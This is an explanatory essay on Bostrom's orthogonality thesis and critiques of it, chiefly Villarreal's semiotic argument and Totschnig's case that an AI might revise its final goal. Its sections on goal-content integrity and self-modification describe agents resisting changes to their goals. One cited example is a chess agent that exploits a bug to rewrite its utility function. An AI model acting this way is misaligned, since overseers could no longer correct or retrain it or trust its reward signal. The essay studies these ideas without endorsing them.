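# Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the objection that intelligent agents need increasingly complex goals

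## What Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is what an agent ultimately wants, and an agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording, stated above, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He repeated it nearly word for word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

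Bostrom argues that we can't assume a superintelligence, a machine whose abilities far exceed any human's, would be wise, curious or kind, though people tend to expect this of very intelligent beings. Such a machine might devote all its ability to a goal that people find pointless. Critics have mostly replied with arguments from moral philosophy. A less common reply concerns knowledge. An agent has to represent its goal using the concepts it has, and those concepts will change as it learns a great deal. Bostrom discussed only briefly whether a goal can stay the same when the agent's concepts change.

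### Intelligence and goals as two axes

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding effective means to an end, whatever the end is. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, illustrates this with a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Some philosophers would call that person irrational, but economists generally would not, as long as the person's preferences are consistent. Bostrom's usage is closer to the economists', but he also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants.

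A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who saves money to buy a boat, and wants the boat to go fishing, may have fishing as their only final goal. Danaher notes that Bostrom never defines the term in the book, though the idea is clear enough for most purposes.

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a logically possible artificial agent. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", so moving along one axis doesn't imply moving along the other. His deliberately odd examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. A third, the paperclip maximizer, has become the stock example in the field. Its goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect.

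A formula from the 2014 book makes the separation easier to see. Bostrom describes an idealised agent that has total evidence *E* and must choose an action *y*:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{w} U(w)\, P(w \mid E, y)$$

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, *P* is the probability the agent gives to each world if it takes action *y*, and *U* is its utility function, which assigns each world a number for how much the agent values it. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its intelligence depends on the quality of *P* and on how well it searches through the actions. *U* specifies its final goal, and a designer could replace *U* without changing anything else. The formula shows why many readers find the thesis close to self-evident, although Bostrom offers it while discussing how to give an AI good values, and it doesn't prove anything about minds in general. One participant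 in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, found the thesis so obvious that they worried they had failed to understand the counterarguments.

### What "more or less" and "in principle" concede

Bostrom accepts that some combinations of intelligence and motivation may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take up a lot of memory. An agent also has a goal, properly speaking, only if the goal is connected to its decisions in some way, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Other constraints appear only over time, in minds that can modify themselves. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

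If we order the goals on the second axis from simple to complex, the memory caveat rules out the corner of the graph that combines low intelligence with very complex goals. Bostrom sets no such limit on the opposite corner, which combines high intelligence with very simple goals and includes his sand-counter, pi-calculator and paperclip maximizer. He thinks that corner would be the easiest for engineers to reach. In the book, he points out that a programmer can easily write code that checks how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but would struggle to write code that measures human flourishing or global justice.

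*A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to this asymmetry on the grounds that Bostrom admits some goals may be too complex for a small mind but never considers that some may be too simple for a large one. The reading group also discussed this issue. One participant suggested that the set of possible goals grows with intelligence, since humans can have goals that a cow cannot conceive of. Bostrom can accept this, because a larger set can still include the simplest goals, and the objection requires that it exclude them. Another participant said that an agent's plans for reaching its final goals will become complicated, but that the goals themselves have no particular reason to. On this view, a being with human-level intelligence could care inherently about only food and sex, although humans care about more.

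The words "in principle" also qualify the thesis. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part. Nor does the thesis imply that strange goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some people who worry about AI slide from the modest claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible to the much stronger claim that one is probable.

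The qualification also matters for the objection about knowledge. The strong version of that objection, that highly intelligent agents *cannot* have simple goals, would be refuted by one coherent example of such an agent. The weaker version, that they *tend* not to, could be true without contradicting Bostrom's thesis. The phrase "more or less" is not broad enough to accommodate the strong version, which would rule out all of Bostrom's own examples.

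### How Bostrom defends the thesis

Bostrom argues for the thesis on the grounds that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. (Stuart Armstrong, then his colleague, later published a longer and more technical defence.) Most of what Bostrom adds is a reply to a family of objections that Danaher calls the "motivating belief objection". These objections suppose that some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, they will acquire certain motives whether or not anyone built those motives in. The most ambitious version adds moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover, and concludes that a superintelligence would discover them and then behave well.

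The philosopher David Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the motivating belief objection fails. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not want to depend on it, so he offers three replies to readers who think Hume was wrong. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs urge. Second, an agent might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Third, somebody might build a system that searches for plans extremely well but has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

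Danaher thinks some of these replies are stronger than others. He thinks a committed moral realist will answer the appeal to overriding desires by insisting that moral beliefs override everything else. The suggestion that intelligence need not bring the motivating beliefs is harder to refute, because an agent can be very good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about every subject. He has trouble imagining a mind with nothing like a belief or a desire. One member of the reading group thought that if other desires can always outweigh motivating beliefs, then Hume's theory is false but so close to true that the difference does not matter.

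Bostrom also defends the thesis by appealing to his narrow definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and these abilities determine what a powerful agent can do to the world. Bostrom argues similarly that even if every fully rational being would grasp moral facts and act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be highly capable at everything else.

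Bostrom's arguments answer the view that knowledge might add a motive, but they don't address whether it might change an existing one. Even if beliefs never create desires, as Hume said, an agent that wants paperclips must have some concept of a paperclip. If learning alters that concept, it may alter what the agent wants without adding a new desire.

### Why agents would protect their final goals

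Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, whatever they are, because it can expect to get more of what it wants now if its future self still wants it. This claim is easy to confuse with orthogonality. Bostrom calls keeping the same final goals goal-content integrity, and he lists it with survival and resources among the things that agents with very different final goals would all find useful. The argument covers only final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals all the time as it learns.

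Bostrom allows exceptions in which an agent would change its final goals. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to make deals with it. It might change its goals because other agents care what those goals are, or because it already has a goal about what sort of agent to be. It might also find that storing some part of its utility function uses more resources than that part will ever be worth, and delete it. In this last case, a capable agent would make its goal simpler, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

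The reading group argued over how far to trust this reasoning. One side held that no agent that wants X would accept an "improvement" that made it stop wanting X. The other side imagined a man with a severe intellectual disability who wants little beyond food, sleep, sex and the absence of pain, but who has a faint wish to be more than he is. They asked whether he would still want only those few things if magic made him a genius. The defender of stable goals replied that the man's other goals had been there all along, too weak or too hopeless to show. I doubt the example is strong evidence for either side, since humans have a great many latent wants and a designed machine might have none. But it does show that Bostrom's argument assumes the agent knows what its goal is, which it must in order to guard it. Bostrom says that people may let their values drift because they do not know precisely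 what those values are. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that a general AI may well come to modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, whereas goal-content integrity concerns what an agent will do to keep the goals it has. An agent whose goals changed every time it read a book would still have some combination of intelligence and goals at each moment, and the changes would not show that any other combination is impossible. Conversely, if all intelligent agents had to have complex goals, the orthogonality thesis would be false even if they guarded those goals fiercely. The two claims are connected only if learning forces simple goals to change. An intelligent mind could then hold a simple goal briefly but not keep it, as with the desire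 to be stupid, and Bostrom's caveat about self-modifying minds would have to become a major exception instead of a minor one.

### Goals and the concepts that express them

We need to distinguish goal content from goal representation to ask whether learning forces such a change. Goal content is the goal's ranking of outcomes. Goal representation is how the agent encodes the goal internally, using the concepts it has. Those concepts belong to the agent's world model, which is its internal account of what exists and how those things behave. A world model's ontology is the set of basic entities and concepts it uses.

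A paperclip maximizer might start out in a factory, with an ontology that contains wire, clips and machines, and encode its goal as a count of clips. If it then learns that asteroids contain iron, it may stop bending wire and start building rockets. Its behaviour is now very different, but the content of its goal is the same, because it still ranks an outcome with more clips above an outcome with fewer.

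When the agent learns physics, "wire" and "clip" drop out of its list of basic entities, which now holds only particles and fields, and it rewrites its goal as a count of certain arrangements of atoms. If the new description picks out exactly the same objects as the old one, only the representation of the goal has changed, even though the description may be enormously longer. Complexity here is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language, and this length depends heavily on the language. A goal that takes one word in a language that has a word for "clip" may take pages in the vocabulary of particles. So a longer encoding does not by itself show that the agent wants anything more complicated.

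If the machine's goal itself changed, it would, for example, come to prefer a universe of staples or stop counting paperclips that nobody could use.

Some cases fall between applying an old goal to new cases and adopting a new goal. Suppose the machine discovers that it can run a simulated world with paperclips in it, or build a clip a few molecules wide that could never hold paper. Its old goal didn't determine whether these count as paperclips, because its old world model could not represent these possibilities. Any answer it now adopts will preserve its ranking of the outcomes it could already conceive of and extend that ranking to new ones. Some people will call this the same goal applied to new cases, and others will call it a new goal. The choice is more than verbal, because two machines that began identical and answered differently would fill the universe with different things.

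In a note to the 2012 paper's list of reasons why an agent might alter its goals, Bostrom writes that an agent that changes its ontology, or system of concepts, might also change its goal representation in order to transpose the old representation into the new ontology. He cites a mathematical treatment by Peter de Blanc. His wording suggests that he thinks of this as translation that preserves the goal's content. He does not discuss what would happen if no exact translation existed.

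Bostrom's 2014 book raises a difficulty about keeping an agent's final goal fixed as it learns. He discusses machines that learn the values their makers intend, using the example of an agent whose goal is to realise whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. The agent's behaviour changes a great deal as it gathers clues about the contents, but Bostrom says its final goal stays the same because it is only learning *about* that goal. However, he adds that such a machine may go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions and have ontological crises. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is stated in concepts that its improved world model no longer contains. Bostrom wants the machine to keep an essentially unchanging final value through these changes and to understand that value better and better, but he says how to achieve this is an open question.

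An endnote connects the difficulty to the formula. The function *U* assigns a value to each possible world, so someone or something has to supply the list of worlds. Bostrom warns that a list based on current physics might leave out the actual world. He says nineteenth-century scientists would probably have omitted curved spacetime and the many-worlds version of quantum theory. Ideally, the AI would have an open-ended ontology that it could extend itself. But each time the list grows, *U* needs values for the new entries, so the two slots that looked separate both depend on the list. Bostrom raises this as a problem for engineers who want an AI to keep complicated human values. He does not ask there whether the paperclip maximizer would have the same problem.

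*A semiotic critique* presents the objection that a final goal gets its meaning from its relations to everything else the agent knows, so any new knowledge the agent can use in its plans changes the goal. On this view, more intelligent agents must have more complex final goals because they know more, and no highly intelligent agent could have a very simple one.

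## The argument that greater intelligence requires more complex goals

*A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* states this objection more explicitly than anything else in the debate. It is a forum post, not an academic paper. Nicolas D Villarreal published it on 3 June 2024 on the blog *Pre-History of an Encounter* and also on LessWrong, where readers criticized several steps of the argument and he replied. He added a sequel three days later and further essays over the next two years, some of which undercut the original argument.

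### Signs and the steps of the argument

Semiotics is the study of signs, and a sign is anything that stands for something else, as the number 14 on a menu may stand for a dish. Villarreal told C. Derick Varn in the podcast *Signs, Symbols, and Silicon* that he learned semiotics mainly from a book by the Italian writer Umberto Eco. A first-order sign stands directly for something the agent observes, as the word "apple" stands for the fruit. A higher-order sign stands for a relation between other signs. Villarreal's example is "apple juice", when someone works out its meaning from knowing what apples and juice are. When Varn suggested that "abstraction" is the ordinary word for a higher-order sign, Villarreal more or less agreed.

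The argument then runs as follows:

1. A goal is an idea. Somewhere in the agent there is a sign for the state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about.
2. A sign has meaning only by contrast with other signs. If the agent could not tell the goal state from the alternatives, it would have no reason to act.
3. A final goal is a higher-order sign, because it has to link the agent's signs for its own actions with its signs for what it is after.
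4. Any new knowledge that the agent can use in planning gives the goal new relations to other signs. Its meaning consists of such relations, so its meaning changes.
5. Intelligence depends on how many orders of sign an agent can create and hold in memory.
6. More intelligent agents therefore have more complex final goals, and a very intelligent agent cannot have a very simple one.

Villarreal thinks Bostrom confuses an agent's motivation, such as the reward its designers train it on, with its final goal, which is a sign the agent forms for itself. He uses two machines to explain the difference. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and closes a circuit that turns on the air conditioning. He treats the bend as a sign for temperature and the state of the circuit as a sign for cooling. Because the strip is also the switch, it links the two signs, and he says this link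 is the thermostat's final goal.

His other machine is an agent that learns to find yellow cheese in many video game mazes. (Researchers have run real experiments of this kind.) If its designers then switch off its learning and put it in a maze where the cheese is white, it may head for yellow objects instead of cheese. According to Villarreal, the agent linked a sign for moving towards yellow with a sign for a higher score during training, and this new sign became its final goal.

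Now suppose the agent is superintelligent and works out that it is inside a game. To get its yellow cheese back, it might have to manipulate the people who make the game, or build a virtual maze of its own. Villarreal says its final goal changes from getting the cheese to getting it by making a virtual environment where the cheese exists, and that the cheese takes on a new meaning as a "digital asset". A less intelligent agent's goal contains no notion of anything outside the game.

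### How little a goal needs

The claims about contrast and higher-order signs are easy to accept, but they don't require goals to become more complex. One commenter objected that a goal state need only differ from some alternatives, not all of them, since a utility function can assign the same number to many outcomes. Villarreal replied that he meant states as the agent represents them, and that the agent can distinguish them by any feature. In that case two categories are enough. He describes the paperclip maximizer's goal as having more paperclips at a later time than at an earlier one, as opposed to the same number or fewer. An agent could know all of chemistry and still sort outcomes into those two groups. If a strip of metal can link actions to a goal, that link doesn't need to be complex either.

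In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nothing in a simple thermostat's few internal states is specifically about heating a house, because they would work just as well if someone unhooked it from the boiler and attached it to a refrigerator. With more kinds of sensors and more ways to act, the thermostat would have states that were about heating in a fuller sense. This lends some support to the idea that goals get their meaning from an agent's connections to the world. But while the extra connections make it clearer what the thermostat's goal is about, they need not add anything to the goal. A thermostat with a fuel gauge and a feed of weather forecasts could still have the goal of keeping the house at 20 degrees.

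### Whether new knowledge changes what a goal means

The idea that each new piece of knowledge changes a goal's meaning is an instance of meaning holism, an older view in the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* defines it as the view that the things that determine our terms' meanings are so interconnected that changing the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. In later forum comments, Villarreal says he wants a theory of "pure difference", in which even an experience such as pain consists only of its differences from other experiences.

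He also takes large language models as evidence, because they learn from the relations between words and yet produce text people find meaningful. In a paper listed in PhilPapers' *Meaning Holism* bibliography, Jumbly Grindrod, J. D. Porter and Nat Hansen agree that such models involve a holistic conception of word meaning. They add that a standard objection to holism is that it makes meanings unstable.

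In *Holism*, Ned Block (1998) explains why instability is a problem. Suppose you believe a claim and then learn something that leads you to reject it. If what you learned changed the meanings of your words, the claim you now reject is not the one you believed, and it is hard to see how you have changed your mind. Agreement between two people becomes hard to explain for the same reason.

Block lists three replies that holists have made, and we can apply each to goals. Some holists say that meanings can be more or less similar, not just the same or different. A paperclip maximizer that read about iron in asteroids would then have a goal almost identical to its old one, which is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. Others propose "two-factor" theories, which separate the role a word plays in someone's thinking from what the word refers to. Reading about asteroids changes the role of "paperclip"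 in the machine's plans, but the word still refers to paperclips. This is close to the distinction between goal representation and goal content. Other holists accept that there is no real difference between changing your meanings and changing your beliefs. Villarreal's claim would then be true of every agent that learns, but only because "its goal changed" would just mean "it learned something".

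Holism doesn't have to imply instability. Henry Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that a moderate holist can reject the instability thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* describes one way to do so. What a person means might depend on all of their beliefs even though many different sets of beliefs produce the same meaning, just as the winner of an election depends on all the votes but one changed vote rarely changes the winner. A commenter raised a similar possibility with Villarreal, that more knowledge might change the relations of the sign for a final goal without changing its meaning. Villarreal answered the commenter's other objections but not this one.

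If every difference in useful knowledge did make a difference to goals, two agents with different useful knowledge could never share a goal. Suppose one of two equally intelligent copies of the paperclip maximizer has studied asteroids and the other the sea floor. They rank every outcome they can both conceive of in the same way, and either would give up its factory if the other could make more clips with it. On the strict view, they still have different final goals. A single machine's final goal would also change whenever it learned anything useful. Villarreal doesn't seem to believe this, since he told a commenter that agents of similar intelligence in similar environments will tend towards similar final goals. His claim requires that goals can be more or less similar, in which case the argument shows only that learning changes goals somewhat.

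Another commenter proposed describing both agents' goals from a fixed outside perspective, such as a human one. We could then say that the smarter agent has a richer conception of its goal without implying that it has a different goal. Villarreal replied that the human perspective only expresses the goal at one moment, with the associations we happen to have. The commenter had already granted that an observer needs assumptions to infer a goal, since the same behaviour can fit both "it wants to win the game" and "it wants to be near yellow pixels". Dennett describes a similar dispute over whether what someone believes is an objective internal fact or partly a matter of interpretation.

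This reply also weakens Villarreal's own conclusion. He wants to say that one agent's goal is more complex than another's, but description length depends on the language, so he needs a common language to compare them. He has no such language if no outside perspective has any authority.

We can test the cheese example by asking how the agent ranks outcomes. Suppose someone restarts the old maze, and the superintelligent agent can walk up to the yellow cheese. If it does so and is satisfied, building a virtual environment was only a means to its goal. Villarreal treats the goal as the last step of a plan, but then counts the steps leading to it as part of the goal.

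The example does raise a difficulty, though, as simulated paperclips did, because the agent has to decide whether cheese in a copied maze counts, or whether it could just edit the game's memory to put a yellow square beside itself. Wolfhart Totschnig's argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* rests on cases like this. But most new knowledge raises no such question. The agent could learn the name of everyone who worked on the game without having to decide what counts as cheese.

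### From a different goal to a more complex one

Even if learning always changed a goal, it could make the goal simpler. An agent might want to keep both the morning star and the evening star in view, and then learn that both are Venus. It then needs only one sign, rather than two, to represent the object of its goal.

To get from change to growth, Villarreal relies on the number of relations between signs. In a later essay, *Structural Estimates of Human Computation*, he gives the number of connections among *n* signs as

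$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is the number of distinct pairs. He guesses that a person has about 100,000 signs (a vocabulary of 20,000 words, multiplied by five for the senses), which makes almost 5 billion connections. But any one sign has connections only to the other 99,999, and learning a new sign adds one connection to each of them. By this measure, the agent's concept of Tuesday grows at exactly the same rate as its goal. An intelligent agent could not have a simple goal because it could not have a simple concept of any kind. Bostrom means something else when he treats counting grains of sand as a simpler goal than promoting justice. One commenter did grant that a goal takes more bits to specify, on average, in a bigger world model, but that is a point about how the agent encodes the goal.

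The argument also rests on its definition of intelligence, which Villarreal calls the structural intelligence thesis. He says he can't necessarily prove it by logic and bases it on what we know of animals and machines. He reasons that an agent with enough higher-order signs could build the logic gates that a general-purpose computer needs, so a capacity for signs is equivalent to a capacity for computation. A commenter objected that, past a fairly low bar, the amount of recursion a system can manage just measures its hardware, while "intelligence" should also describe something about its software. Villarreal answered that he meant how many layers of signs a system can build on one another, not loops in a program. He pointed out that a neural network with one layer can't represent what a network with several can.

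He later conceded much of this. In *Structural Estimates of Human Computation* he writes that the thesis is "nothing more nor less" than the claim that intelligence is related to computation and memory. Bostrom could accept that claim, because a mind with an enormous memory can use nearly all of it for physics and very little for its goal.

Villarreal himself describes such an agent in the original post, with many higher-order signs for knowledge and a single first-order sign for its motivation. He says we should expect an agent with just as many signs for knowledge, and an equal number for motivation, to be more intelligent, all else being equal. That is true if we measure intelligence by counting signs, but the extra signs for motivation may not help at all if we measure it by skill at finding means to an end, as Bostrom does. Even if the first agent is less intelligent, that doesn't make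 it impossible.

### Whether an agent can shield its goal from other knowledge

The argument also needs the order of a sign to be a fact about the agent. One commenter objected that the order depends on how we define the sign. For example, some fields of mathematics treat real numbers as basic objects, while others define them as relations on the rational numbers. Similarly, we can define two things as equal if they are the same object or if they have all the same properties. Villarreal replied that these are different signs that share a name, and that they don't contain the same information because someone could know one without knowing the other. He gave Varn the example of temperature, which most people treat as a first-order sign but scientists treat as second-order because they approach it through several theories as well as measurements.

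This is a reasonable reply, but if the same name can go with a first-order sign or a higher-order one, an agent could use the first-order sign for its goal. Villarreal calls the replacement of a higher-order sign by a first-order one "sign function collapse". In an October 2024 essay, he illustrates it by imagining that "apple" comes to mean pine cones and "juice" comes to mean sweat, while we go on using "apple juice" for the same drink. A goal that had collapsed in this way would keep its meaning while the concepts around it changed. In *AI Timelines on the Precipice* (2026), he also suggests that a mind might save computation by having separate networks of signs, so that the meanings of some signs don't affect the meanings of others.

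Either arrangement might shield a simple goal from most new knowledge. According to the original post, though, if an agent could not update its understanding of its goal, the goal might stop making sense in light of what the agent had learned. This is a reason to expect problems with some goals, such as those that rest on a false theory, but not with every simple goal.

### Learning as a rival to every other goal

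Villarreal has another argument that doesn't depend on what goals mean. An agent with a consistent utility function ranks the outcomes it knows about, but it is unclear what value it should give to outcomes it knows nothing about. He thinks the agent will probably get stuck with the best option it has found so far unless exploration becomes its final goal. Designers often deal with this by splitting training into separate phases for exploring and improving behaviour, but they still decide in advance what there is to explore.

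Villarreal concludes that learning competes to some degree with every other goal. Bostrom treated the desire to be stupid as a special case, but he thinks nearly all goals are incompatible with some level of intelligence, and that only the goal of intelligence itself would be perfectly compatible with every level.

A commenter replied that exploration can be a means to an end. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has 100 days left to run. It could spend the first day testing a new method that has a one in ten chance of making 1,000 clips a day. If it doesn't run the test, it will make 10,000 clips. If it does, it can expect to average 190 clips a day (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100) for the other 99 days, which comes to 18,810. It has good reason to run the test even if it doesn't value learning for its own sake.

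Villarreal points out that we can't know what kind of knowledge will be useful until we investigate, so the machine might not have odds like these to work with. I think that is a fair point about discoveries nobody could foresee. A paperclip maximizer may well learn less than an agent with the same resources that loves learning for its own sake. But that doesn't set an upper limit on the paperclip maximizer's intelligence. A machine that needs to understand physics, engineering and human psychology to protect its factories has reason to learn a great deal.

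Some evidence from training favours Villarreal. A comment on another LessWrong post, *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, discusses agents that learn to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice, and an agent is much more likely to win if its designers reward it for things like exploring and finding resources. For agents built this way, the choice of goal affects how capable they become. The commenter calls this a failure of orthogonality "relative to an architecture", which is a narrower claim than Villarreal's.

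His own solution is to let value spread from one sign to another. He thinks this happens in people, since remembering a pleasant experience can itself be pleasant. An agent like this would explore because new signs could lead it to new pleasures. It would also have inconsistent preferences, because almost any activity could become its final goal for a while.

### The sequel's use of Goodhart's law

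In the sequel, Villarreal notices a problem with the claim that intelligence is the one goal that always fits. Intelligence is a higher-order sign in his system because it involves ranking plans against a goal, but he had also said that consistent optimizers pursue first-order signs. He now argues that they can't pursue intelligence either, because of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

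Villarreal returns to the thermostat. An agent whose goal is for the metal strip to be bent and the air conditioning to be on could screw the strip into a bent position and attach it to an air conditioner that is already running, but then the strip would no longer be a sign of temperature. An agent that wanted to preserve the relation between the signs as well would put a heater next to the thermostat. Villarreal argues that a consistent optimizer has to rank states of the world, and that this requires it to replace the higher-order sign with something it can measure directly. If its goal were intelligence, it would end up maximizing some measure of intelligence, and at some point that measure would no longer match actual intelligence. Together with his earlier claim, this implies that no goal a consistent optimizer can pursue is compatible with every level of intelligence.

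Goodhart's law is a problem for people who design AI systems, but it doesn't limit what an agent can consistently prefer. In Bostrom's formula, *U* gives a value to each possible world, so an agent can consistently prefer a world where heat bent the strip to one where a screw did. Villarreal also says that if we rank combinations of money and pizza, we turn two lists into one and may lose what the originals stood for. But each item on the combined list still specifies an amount of money and a type of pizza.

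The sequel also conflicts with the original post, which required every final goal to be a higher-order sign. If consistent optimizers can pursue only first-order signs, an agent can have a final goal without a higher-order sign for it. Villarreal's October 2024 essay goes further and imagines a "windup bomb", a machine with a preprogrammed world model and a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. He accepts that humans might be unable to stop it, whatever new knowledge they created. He considers it less intelligent than a person in one respect, because he denies that it could come up with anything new. Still, a machine that could defeat humanity to make paperclips is very close to Bostrom's example.

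*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* (2025) restates the case with fewer terms from semiotics. Villarreal describes an agent that uses one function to turn sensor data into internal variables, a second to relate those variables to each other, and a third to rank the possibilities. The agent always senses the world before it ranks anything, so its variables may no longer match the world by the time it does the ranking. Readers found the notation hard to follow. One complained that Villarreal used the letter *f* for different functions, and that it was unclear what the second function did once training had fixed a network's weights.

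Villarreal gives the example of a scientist who is deciding whether to search for alien life and has no idea whether the search would lead to an invasion, peaceful contact or just a Nobel Prize. He says the scientist can't rank the search consistently, because its possible results belong at very different places in the ranking. He adds that choosing to search need not be a "dominated" strategy, meaning one sure to leave the scientist worse off than some alternative would.

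But people can be unsure what an action will lead to and still have consistent preferences about the results. And if the scientist values the search itself, as he suggests, a consistent ranking can put it near the top. In a footnote, he answers a version of this objection by saying that it depends on how we divide up the choices. Even if the example succeeded, it would show that intelligent agents have inconsistent preferences, not that their goals become more complex.

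### The forecast about machine learning

In the comments on the sequel, Villarreal said that machines are limited "at a pretty basic level" because they can't take higher-order signs as goals, and that researchers had got around this only by finding more data. He predicted that machines would never be more generally intelligent than humans unless they could be curious about arbitrary subjects, as humans are. In his October 2024 essay, he added that a machine without higher-order goals can't create anything new. He reasoned that we can't point to something that doesn't exist yet, such as a theory of quantum gravity, so we have to describe it by the role it would play.

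In early 2026, he made a more detailed forecast in *AI Timelines on the Precipice*: larger language models could not fully replace humans unless they kept learning, supercomputers would be powerful enough for human-level AI between 2031 and 2033, and progress would then level off. He expects this plateau because he thinks the processing required rises exponentially with the number of signs, *n*. But his formula for it is the square of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows roughly as the fourth power of *n*, much more slowly than an exponential. Doubling the number of signs would multiply the processing required by about 16.

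By late 2026, AI systems had made important discoveries. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They stated that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as quoted in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

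These results are strong evidence against the prediction that machine learning can't produce anything new. Villarreal could reply that humans chose the problems, so the systems still weren't curious about arbitrary subjects. He could also say that the systems must have had higher-order goals, but that would mean existing training methods can produce such goals, so the limit he described doesn't exist.

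We can learn much less from the results about whether knowledge changes a goal's meaning, since we don't know what final goals these systems have, if any. But the results show that looking for something new doesn't require inconsistent preferences. Before November 2026, nobody could point to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so by Villarreal's standard anyone looking for one had a higher-order goal. Yet a proof checker ranks outcomes in a very simple way, by accepting or rejecting each attempt, even when the successful attempt is 17 million lines long.

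## The argument that learning about the world reinterprets a goal

Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Universidad Diego Portales in Chile, also thinks that an agent's goal depends on what the agent knows, but he doesn't rely on a theory of signs or make any claim about complexity. He published his argument in 2020 as *Fully Autonomous AI*, in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can carry out its task without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean that an agent decides for itself what to aim at, which Immanuel Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues that a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense, though he doesn't think anyone can build one today.

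### The finality argument

Totschnig argues against what he calls the finality argument, which he finds in Bostrom and in earlier writers on the dangers of advanced AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro. According to this argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, because doing so would make achieving that goal less likely. This is a stricter form of Bostrom's goal-content integrity, which allows exceptions. In Totschnig's other formulation, an agent could justify changing its final goal only by appealing to a higher goal, and a final goal by definition has no goal above it.

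Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They imagine an agent that can rewrite itself whenever it acts. What they call a realistic agent gives each action the value

$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and observed so far, *a* is an action that may include rewriting itself, and *h′* is the history after the next observation. The agent's current utility function is *u*ₜ, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. *V* is the value of following *π′*, the rule for choosing actions that the agent will have after *a*. The agent also uses *u*ₜ to judge that future, even if *a* would give it a different utility function.

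Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its future self would stop trying to win. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then, does use it. An "ignorant" agent ignores how rewriting itself will affect its later choices, so it has no preference and may damage itself by accident. They prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function, however it rewrites itself.

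Real agents may not meet these conditions. Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, that no agent has a perfect model of the world. Even an agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore change it by accident.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) and deny that dropping a goal is a failure of instrumental reasoning. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button,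 because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. The critic's view fits Bostrom's formula better, since an agent that cares about how the world turns out will count the unfinished wall as a loss. Gallow also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires, even for an agent whose desires are random.

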